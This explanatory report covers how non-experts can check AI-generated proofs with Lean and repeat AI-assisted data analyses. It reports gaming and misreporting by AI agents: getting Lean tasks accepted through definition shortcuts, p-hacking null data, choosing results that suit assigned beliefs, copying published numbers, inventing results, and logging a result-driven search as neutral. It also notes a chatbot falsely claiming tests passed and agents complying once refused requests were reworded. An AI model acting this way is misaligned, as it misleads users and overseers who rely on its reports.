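First Proof includes an example of copies of a model sharing an error. On problem 3, two of the four systems ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of them an elaborate system built at UCLA. Both based their proofs on much the same pair of lemmas and credited them to published sources that don't appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas, so anyone who took the agreement between the two proofs as confirmation would have been misled. A third system, which relied mainly on the same model but also called others, avoided the error and correctly proved some special cases.

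An and colleagues saw a similar problem while developing QED. In early versions, the same model wrote each proof and then checked it in a separate call. The second call didn't include the reasoning from the first, yet the model often missed subtle flaws in the proof.

Another company's model should make somewhat different mistakes, but it can still make the same one. In Chandra and colleagues' physics test, one problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and a third model, DeepSeek, all calculated lengths instead of the areas the problem called for. A user who asked any two of them might have received matching wrong answers.

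How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two reviewers each have OSVerify's rates on FirstProof-Eval, and 1% of claims are valid. If their errors are independent, both pass an invalid claim 17.6% of the time (0.42²) and a valid one about 90% of the time. By the formula, an expert then reads about 20 approved results for each valid one, down from 45 with a single reviewer. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, like a follower of Goldman's guru, the expert still reads 45. The shared mistakes in the physics test are a reason not to assume independence.

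How the reviewer works may matter more than which company made it. Nie and colleagues describe a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human review and 12 rounds of AI review with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI missed a mistake in an early version, which OSVerify then found. This is a single success that the developers chose to report, and one of them was also an author of the proof. But QED's results also suggest this, because in the runs with 17 correct approvals, GPT-5.5 was checking proofs that GPT-5.5 had written.

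Neither case is a controlled comparison, but a user with limited time would probably do better to run a careful search for specific errors with one good model than to collect general approvals from several. Using a different company's model for that search takes little extra effort and may catch errors the first model would miss.

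## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to people

Even a good AI reviewer can miss a bad step, while the proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. But a person or a model first has to translate the claim into Lean's language, and people still have to check that the translation matches the original claim.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Here is the statement of the earlier claim that n² + n + 41 is always odd:

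`theorem always_odd (n : ℕ) : Odd (n^2 + n + 41)`

The name `always_odd` has no effect on the meaning. The bracket makes n a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The claim follows the second colon. The word `Odd` comes from Mathlib, which defines a number as odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k. A proof therefore has to supply such a k for every n, and k = (n² + n)/2 + 20 works.

People who write formal proofs rarely write out every logical step. They cite theorems from Mathlib and use *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. In an example from Kontorovich, a textbook proof that √2 is irrational took about 140 lines of Lean. Mathlib already contained the theorem, so one citation could have replaced the whole proof.

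Lean then assembles the full proof and passes it to the *kernel*, the program that checks it. A faulty tactic or a model's error can produce an invalid proof, but the kernel should reject it. The developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) explain in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from the library. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians group equivalent objects and treat them as one. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in quantum complexity theory in which language-model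 agents wrote all the code. The project's main theorem depends on just these three axioms.

A non-expert can trust a derivation they can't read because they can run the check on their own computer. They have to trust the kernel and the axioms, but these are the same for every theorem. The proof's length and its author's honesty don't matter. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but several separately written programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they are unlikely to share a bug.

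### True theorems that miss their target

Lean also accepts this theorem, which comes with its complete proof:

`theorem strange (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega`

The proof is the single word `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic n − (n + 1) is −1, but the natural numbers don't include −1, so Lean makes subtraction stop at zero. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers. The theorem is true for Lean's subtraction but false for the subtraction most readers have in mind. Lean similarly defines division by zero and the square root of −1 to be 0.

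Such conventions can make a true claim false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) cites a problem about two sets of numbers. The first set contains every a² + 1 and the second every b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, the second set is 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ... and contains the first set, which starts at 2. In the Lean version, b² − 4b is zero instead of negative when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the second set starts at 5. It no longer contains the first set, because 2 is missing.

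A theorem can also have conditions that nothing meets. One problem in the same audit concerned an endlessly repeating word and its minimal period, the shortest shift after which the word matches itself. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but did not exclude zero. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word met the condition and the theorem was vacuous. Lean would have accepted a proof of the theorem or of one with the opposite conclusion. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

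Kontorovich describes a third way a formal statement can fail to match the original problem. A competition problem may ask which whole numbers have a certain property. A careless Lean version claims only that there is a set S equal to the set of numbers with that property, which can be proved by choosing S to be that set, without working out which numbers are in it. A faithful version has to give the answer explicitly, such as {1, 2, 4}.

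Mistakes like these can go unnoticed until someone finds the proof suspiciously easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the mistranslation before. A very short proof of a famous open problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

### Two audits of formal proofs

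Gusev and Bernal Neira cite one audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs and another that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks. Both figures are accurate, but the original papers show that each applies to a narrower problem than readers might assume.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from 2025, on 659 problems from a university competition. The model had 128 attempts at each problem, and Lean appeared to accept its proofs of 44. Someone writing a proof in Lean can postpone a step by writing `sorry`, and Lean lets the step through with a warning. In 19 of the 44 proofs, the model had used a tactic with a bug that left a step unproved without writing `sorry` or triggering the warning. The list of axioms each proof relied on showed the gap in all 19, because it included `sorryAx`, the placeholder axiom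 behind every `sorry`.

Bodla and Yang listed the axioms of every compiled proof from three models on four benchmarks, and found the problem only with this model on this benchmark. Newer versions of Lean no longer have the bug. So 19 in 44 isn't an estimate of how often Lean proofs are fake. Successful compilation doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid, but a one-line command catches this kind of gap.

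The command doesn't catch a trick in a definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a group of AI research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. If an author redefines `Odd` so that every number counts as odd, `always_odd` becomes trivial to prove and the axiom list still looks normal.

For the second audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of formal problems, in 13 published versions with about 10,000 entries. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, software could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that no object met the conditions. Half of these came from one collection of 325 problems, whose files declared many claims as axioms, so a solver could "prove" a claim by citing it. In the other collections, about 2% of entries had a certified defect, though this figure counts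 some problems more than once because they appear in several versions.

The true share of bad statements could still be much higher, because software can't certify most cases where a formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues documented most of the wrong domains and missing assumptions separately, by comparing statements with the original problems, although Gusev and Bernal Neira list these among the certified defects.

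An example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows how hard it is to compare a Lean statement with the original. A textbook exercise assumes a finite-dimensional space, and the Lean version drops that assumption, which they call essential. But with the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, the result also holds in infinite dimensions. The Lean version is therefore a stronger theorem that is still true, and a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

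### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI says an internal model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what reviewers had established about the results by late August.

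A review of 18 assessments, each of one chapter of OpenAI's manuscript, reports that no confirmed substantive error in a main result survives. The assessments didn't come from 18 independent reviewers, and they vary in depth. In one assessment of Chapter 1, the reviewer recalculated a central constant but accepted the estimates around it without rederiving them. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment.

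The main remaining reservation concerns Chapter 8, on a conjecture about volumes by the mathematician Eugène Ehrhart. Neither reviewer found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error and from an explanation that is merely too brief.

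This doubt concerns the written proof. OpenAI's public Lean files list no unfinished steps for the main results of any chapter. If the Lean statement for Chapter 8 matches the published theorem, the theorem holds even if the written proof has a gap. A specialist with an hour might do more good by comparing the two statements than by reconstructing the compressed steps.

#### The missing overbar

In Chapter 6, an early reviewer thought a lemma's condition was reversed. The manuscript required the average probability of failure to exceed a threshold, and it marked failure with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had deleted the bar, so the extracted formula referred to success instead. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewer could even have supported it with a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the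 typeset page.

Anyone who uploads a PDF to a chatbot can run into the same problem. If an objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index, the user should check the formula on the page itself, or paste in an image of it, before believing the objection.

#### Three versions of a claim

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript, and the advertised achievement. Comparing the two theorems means checking whether they have the same meaning. Comparing the manuscript's theorem with the advertised achievement also involves scope, earlier work and credit.

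Chapter 4 shows why it helps to distinguish a result's headline claim from its full theorem. A conjecture by Alain Connes implied that certain groups with the same associated algebra must be the same group. OpenAI's Lean theorem gives an infinite family of different groups that share one algebra. The mathematician Zhou independently found a single pair of such groups, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so the headline claim that it is false now has a second source, but the stronger theorem about an infinite family still depends on OpenAI's work.

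Chapter 7 has better support. OpenAI proved that a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is hard to solve even approximately. In a later paper, Song proved that it stays hard even if a far looser approximation is allowed. If both papers define the problem the same way, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without a force. A reader can therefore trust the Lean proof completely and still wrongly believe that it settled that version.

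#### How far to trust the auditors

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they are not independent of the record they judge. They organised the review project, contributed to it (including the Chapter 6 audit), and used AI to help write their article. Reviewers were asked to use an assessment form from Naturally Intelligent Systems, which one of the two gives as his affiliation. The form appeared two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The article's title describes the audit as human, but the archive doesn't always show how much AI contributed to a report.

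They are open about the unfinished checks and the withdrawn objection, which makes their account more credible. Even so, failing to find errors is limited evidence that there are none. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials, mostly in medicine, in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the flaws that researchers had planted in a manuscript.

This audit counted only errors "in a main result", so it could have passed papers like the 11 OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes but whose conclusions held after revision. For the ten theorems themselves, the Lean files are stronger evidence than the reviews. The reviews are most useful where they compare the Lean statements with the manuscript, or show that the definitions mean what mathematicians expect.

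### Checking the statement without reading the proof

A non-expert can start with the axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, should list at most the standard three: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap. `Lean.ofReduceBool` means the proof relies on Lean's much larger compiler, where bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Any other name is an extra assumption, and the author should explain it.

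This works better than searching the file for the word "sorry". The search would have missed Bodla and Yang's 19 bad proofs, and it can raise false alarms, because some files use the word deliberately to mark a target statement. Lean's developers also offer a tool called comparator, which checks that a proof establishes a separately written statement and uses only approved axioms. A chatbot can explain how to run these commands, but the user should read Lean's own output, because a chatbot can misreport results, as ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks that tests had succeeded when they had not.

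The next step is to look for words that have changed meaning. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning. The reviewer looks for ways the file could compile and still be wrong. It compares the statement character by character with a fixed original and checks whether the author has defined a new term with the same name as one in Mathlib. A user can give the same instructions to a chatbot in a new conversation.

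#### Trying the definitions on known cases

A definition of "odd" should accept 3 and reject 4. A definition of "minimal period" should give 2 for the word that repeats "ab" forever. The faulty definition described earlier would have failed this test, because under it no word had a minimal period.

The conditions of a theorem need a similar test. The user can ask a model for an object that meets all of them, with a Lean proof that it does. Such an object shows that the theorem applies to something. The user can also ask for a Lean proof that the conditions contradict one another, which would show that the theorem applies to nothing. If the model finds neither, the question stays open, and the user should ask a specialist for an example.

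Finding one object that meets a theorem's assumptions isn't always enough, because the theorem may hold only for uninteresting objects. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, in which a class of functions turned out to contain only the function that is zero everywhere. Lean had accepted the statement, but a human reviewer noticed the problem. A user should therefore ask for an example that a specialist would recognise as typical.

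*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a test of a formal proof in geometry. The proof relied on published theorems that the team had entered as assumptions, and one faulty assumption could have made any statement provable. The team had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result they believed was out of reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed theorems. Success at either would have suggested an error in the formalisation. The team also replaced assumptions, one at a time, with proofs in Lean.

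#### Translating back

The user can also ask someone who has not seen the original claim, or a fresh chatbot, to translate the Lean statement and its definitions into plain English. The user then compares the translation with the claim. Comments and informative names should be removed or replaced first, since the translator could guess the claim from a theorem name like `infinitely_many_twin_primes`. The user should also ask about operations that behave unusually in Lean, such as subtraction.

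The evidence for this check is indirect. Models often agree with a user's claim, and some correct a false statement without saying so when they translate it. A translator who doesn't know the intended claim has less opportunity to do either. But the translator can still misread the Lean code, so two separate translations are better than one.

Asking a model to find differences between the two versions is quicker, but it produces many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2, and even a list of mostly false warnings can give a specialist specific points to check.

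#### Asking an expert one short question

Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a theorem's statement and definitions are usually far shorter than its proof. A specialist who would never read a long proof may therefore agree to read its statement. In the quantum complexity project, the team and an author of the original paper checked the main theorem and every definition behind it, down to Lean's basic terms, for weakened conclusions and unintended conditions.

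A user can make this even easier by adopting a statement that experts wrote before the proof existed, such as the one for Erdős problem 1196 in Google DeepMind's public collection. Such statements can also be wrong, as problem 124 shows, but at least the prover did not write them to suit the proof.

The expert should know which claims the Lean file covers. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that goes through a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems and reports how well the Lean code covers each one. This is useful because a paper can make claims that its Lean code doesn't prove. The geometry project's paper, for example, states a bound for all dimensions that the Lean code doesn't establish, since the main theorem doesn't need it.

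### Whether to accept a proof that nobody can explain

Kontorovich would accept a formal proof even if nobody understood why the theorem was true, as long as the axioms were standard and an expert had confirmed the statement. He writes that he would gladly use an AI that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof and he could read the formal statements. He has already done this on a small scale, when AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, proved a fact he needed about the function behind the Riemann hypothesis. Even an expert in Lean could barely follow the proof, but it compiled, and Kontorovich accepted it.

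Kontorovich's example is easier than the general case because he already knew that the fact followed from theorems in the library. Lean only saved him writing out the details. A non-expert with a new theorem lacks that background. Kontorovich discloses that he sits on an advisory board of the organisation that develops Lean.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao agrees that formal checking can settle whether a proof is correct, regardless of its author's reputation or diligence. But he treats verification as the second of five stages. After someone finds and checks a proof, someone has to explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb and accept it, and the field eventually works it into its textbooks. He thinks authors can encourage acceptance but can't produce it with better tools, and that human referees are still necessary.

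Tao also warns that a polished explanation can hide what matters. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs often present hard and easy steps as if they were equally simple. A smooth chatbot summary is therefore not enough to make an unexplained proof understood.

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) objects more strongly. His example is the Navier–Stokes proof, which has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote, soon after its release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it. He accepts that computers have long helped with proofs. For the four-colour theorem of 1976, a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. He fears a proof too complicated for anyone to understand in a lifetime.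 He expects AI systems to produce such proofs because their training rewards them for passing the checker but not for readability.

Other mathematicians share part of this concern. According to *From Solvers to Research*, Tim Gowers stresses the insight that makes a correct solution understandable, and Maryna Viazovska says the value of mathematics lies in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

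These critics and Kontorovich disagree about truth less than they seem to. Gamburd says he doesn't object to a certificate used for its proper purpose, which is to show that every step of a proof holds. He objects because he thinks mathematics exists to help people see why something is true. Someone who only needs to know whether an algorithm always gives the right answer can accept the checked proof and leave the explanation for later, but someone who wants to contribute to a field needs the explanation too.

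Understanding also has a practical use that Kontorovich underrates. People who know why a theorem should hold are more likely to notice when its formal version is too weak, too easy to prove or applies to nothing. When a proof comes without an explanation, people are more likely to miss these faults, so its statement deserves a more careful check than usual.

Partial understanding may be enough to test a proof. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) tested a difficult proof about heat flow in disordered chains of quantum particles by carrying out its central construction on a computer. The proof sets a tiny minimum probability for certain rare insulating stretches. In chains of up to 32 particles, the calculated probability exceeded that minimum by as much as six or seven orders of magnitude. People wrote this proof, but Scardicchio and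 Sondhi recommend such "human friendly" tests for AI-generated proofs too, including formally checked ones.

The calculation shows that the mechanism in the proof operates in the system physicists care about, which Lean can't establish. But the calculation doesn't prove the theorem for longer chains. The nearest equivalent for a non-expert is to work out a few small cases by hand.

Even a proof that passes every check may go unread. Tao writes that the Erdős problems site holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct, and that a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them. Several submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so themselves. A submitter in that position can reasonably describe a theorem as checked by Lean, provide the axiom list and the plain-English statement, and say that nobody has yet explained the proof.

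## Repeating AI-assisted data analyses

No proof assistant can check a claim like "rain reduces this shop's sales", but the person who made the claim can repeat the analysis, and AI has made that easy. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads files, writes programs and runs them with little or no supervision, so a user can get ten more analyses of the same records in an afternoon.

How much someone can learn from repeating an analysis depends on which parts of it change. Reproducing the analysis would repeat the chatbot's mistake of counting days when the shop was closed as days with no sales. A second agent reanalyzing the data might leave those days out, and the owner could then trace the different answer to the closed days.

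| Problem | Reproduction | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented or miscopied a number | Catches it | May catch it |
| The program contains a mistake | Repeats it | Catches it if the new program avoids the mistake |
| The result depends on one debatable choice | Misses it | Catches it if some analyses choose differently |
| Someone reported the best of many analyses | Misses it | Often shows that the result is unusual |
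| The records are wrong | Misses it | Usually misses it |

### Rerunning published analyses

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the rest, ChatGPT led the work, and the members were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code themselves.

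| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 29 of 33 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

Teams with ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. A major error was one that could affect the article's claims, such as a wrongly merged dataset. Automation bias could explain the difference in errors found, though the trial didn't test for it. The teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found the most major errors, so the gap may be smaller with other software.

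The trial also shows that a successful reproduction does not prove the code is correct. Every event included studies with coding errors known to the organisers, who had still reproduced the selected results beforehand with only minor adjustments. A team could therefore match every number without noticing the errors.

The participants ranged from master's students to professors, so they had more expertise than the non-experts this report is about, and everyone who used ChatGPT had taken an hour of training in it. The teams led by ChatGPT come closest to a person who can't read the code, but even they would have had a better idea of what a plausible result looks like. The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than today's tools.

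Newer agents reproduce results far more reliably. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two of them the data and code from 54 papers and 221 results to reproduce. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right and reproduced 78.0% of the papers completely. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Nearly all of these results had already come out the same in three manual runs, so the rates would be lower for the incomplete files that many researchers leave behind.

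Codex often failed because the code needed a software package that wasn't installed, or looked for a file in a folder that existed only on the original author's computer. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the results. A non-expert will notice a missing answer, but about a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong.

#### Hiding the expected answer

Ten of the 221 results could not be reproduced because the data or code was missing, and the agents should have reported this. Both did so every time when they had only the replication files. When they could also read the original paper, Claude Code did so 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published numbers.

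Alizadeh and colleagues then supplied the paper and told the agents to favour results close to the published ones. Accuracy on the ten impossible results was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both declines to the instruction. That fits Codex, but Claude Code's accuracy had been slightly lower with the paper and no instruction, so seeing the expected answer seems to have been enough to cause its decline.

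A user who wants a reproduction should therefore start a new session with the raw data and the program, leave out the earlier report and any saved results, and compare the numbers personally. This is a good way to catch invented results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that in pilot runs some agents confidently reported results they had made up, and others recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data.

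### Thousands of analyses of the same data

Reanalysis by people is slow and expensive. In one well-known project, 29 research teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.

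Bertran and colleagues repeated this kind of project with AI agents, using the football records, an experiment on whether AI help slows programmers down, and a survey of American voters. The researchers told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate but let them choose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use. Of 4,946 runs across four AI models, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor.

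The survey question was whether people who watch more television news have political positions that match their ideology more closely. Even among the runs that passed, the agents' estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive.

The agents were also given different *personas*, which are prompt descriptions of the attitude to take. The most sceptical persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most eager one explicitly encouraged the agent to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points on the survey and 66 on the programming experiment. The results varied much less when agents were only told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most eager persona and 21% of those with the most sceptical one. Excluding these runs reduced the difference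 between the personas but did not eliminate it.

AI agents reach different results even when nobody steers them. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse twelve years of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The main question for the regression was whether departments that made more appointments also reappointed a larger share of people. They ran each model with two styles of prompt and four settings for randomness, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

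The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. Most of the variation came from decisions made before any statistics, such as how to sort the records and what to do about missing names. Runs still differed with the randomness set to zero. The models could not inspect and correct their results the way a coding agent would, so the spread might be different in ordinary use.

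The study also shows why agreement between reruns can mislead. When a model's reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower. Averaging many such runs would have given a precise figure that was still too low. One model, Gemini Flash 3, failed at the same step in every run with one style of prompt because it mishandled a file path.

### Agents compared with 42 human teams

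Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, on which human researchers had split along political lines. In an earlier project, 42 research teams with a known stance on immigration had analysed the same surveys to answer this question. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support, and teams that favoured it tended to find the opposite. On average, their estimates of how much support changes for each extra percentage point of immigrants differed by 2.8 percentage points.

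Miao and colleagues gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Twelve of 17 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 17 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one.

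The two groups had almost the same results in the first round, then diverged because they reacted differently to what they found. Two agents with opposite beliefs saw nearly identical negative estimates in their first simple models. The anti-immigration agent treated the pattern as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to adjust for them. Either reaction would be reasonable on its own. The agents then widened the gap further by choosing to report models that suited their beliefs.

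Reviewers had trouble spotting this. Miao and colleagues ran the same experiment on three other questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, producing 160 reports in total. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged a sample of 40 and accepted 31 (78%) by majority. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and they saw a summary of each analysis without the other 99 models. Readers of published articles usually get a similar summary.

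#### Personas and newer models

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. They found much the same split as before with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the split disappeared with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. No agent using the newer models reported a significant result in line with its persona.

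They also found that Miao and colleagues give the gap in statistical strength between the two groups as −5.7 in the text but −4.2 in one of the figures. Reproducing an analysis is a good way to catch this kind of discrepancy.

Newer models can still select their results. When given a different request, GPT-6-Luna found significant effects almost everywhere, including in data that contained none.

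### Why the best of many analyses misleads

Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, so the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The analyst therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. If the report mentions only one of these, a reader will think the chance of a false positive was 5%.

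Tests on a single dataset usually overlap, which tends to lower the 64% but doesn't remove the problem. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, asked Claude Code whether a dataset about 100 people contained any interesting patterns. It compared every pair of variables and first reported its strongest result, that more educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. A dataset with only 11 variables has 55 pairs, so even if none were related, we would expect about one pair to reach a p-value that low by chance.

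Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often agents do this. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and model.

GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 simulated trials. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give at least one false finding about 60% of the time. An agent that also tries different subgroups and statistical models can easily exceed that rate. GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 cases when Gunsilius and colleagues used realistic data, taken from three published studies, and made sure the treatment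 had no effect.

The programs themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new simulated trials with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, which is about the rate expected by chance. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to use good methods from the willingness to accept what the evidence supports. These agents had the ability but not the willingness, so a user who checks only whether the code is correct will miss the problem.

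Readers also can't rely on an agent's own description of its search. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, although it had described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

#### When users ask for significance

Some users ask for this kind of search directly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some experimenters asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to remove a particular date. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. The paper also cites a study by Asher and colleagues, in which coding agents refused to search for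 significant results but complied when the request was reworded to sound legitimate.

Pressure to support a hypothesis can also change an agent's conclusion more than its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to pick the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis about immigration. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, but its verdict on the hypothesis reversed. A user should therefore ask for a table of every estimate and read it before reading the verdict.

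### Fixing the analysis in advance

The simplest protection is to decide how to analyze the data before the agent sees it. Deciding only what to measure is not enough. When Bertran and colleagues specified the exact quantity, the agents' results still ranged from negative to positive. Miao and colleagues also specified it and found similar gaps between personas.

A complete plan works better. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football project, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. A plan for the shop might specify which dates to include, what to do with days with no entry, how much rain makes a day "rainy", which other factors to adjust for, and what result would count against the claim. A non-expert can draft it with a chatbot that has seen the column names but none of the data. It should fit on a page, so a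 specialist might agree to look at it.

A dated plan may not persuade anyone else, because the user could have tried many analyses before writing it. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents tested 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect analyses that rely on language models, and proposes committing to a plan for the next language model instead.

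Another option is to hold back some of the data. The shop owner could give the agent last year's records, let it explore them freely, and then run its final program unchanged on this year's. The simulations suggest that this is a strong check. Agents found an apparent effect in nearly every trial where there was none, but their programs found it again in only about one new trial in 20. However, real effects can also fail the check. When the programme actually raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the agents' programs gave a significant result in 67.9% of new trials.

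### Running many analyses and reporting all of them

If no plan is obviously best, the user can ask for many analyses instead. Each should start in a new session with the same neutral prompt. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies. The user should keep every result, including the unremarkable ones, and publish the prompts along with the code, as Bertran and colleagues advise.

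In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Jessica Hullman warns against counting the results like votes. She asked Claude Code to vary the analysis in one of her own papers, and it summarised the outcome as the share of versions with a significant result. That share is not a probability, because the versions are not a random sample of anything. In the immigration data, 71% of 4,392 acceptable analyses gave a negative estimate, but this doesn't mean that the effect has a 71% chance of being negative. The figure would have been different if the agents had chosen other measures.

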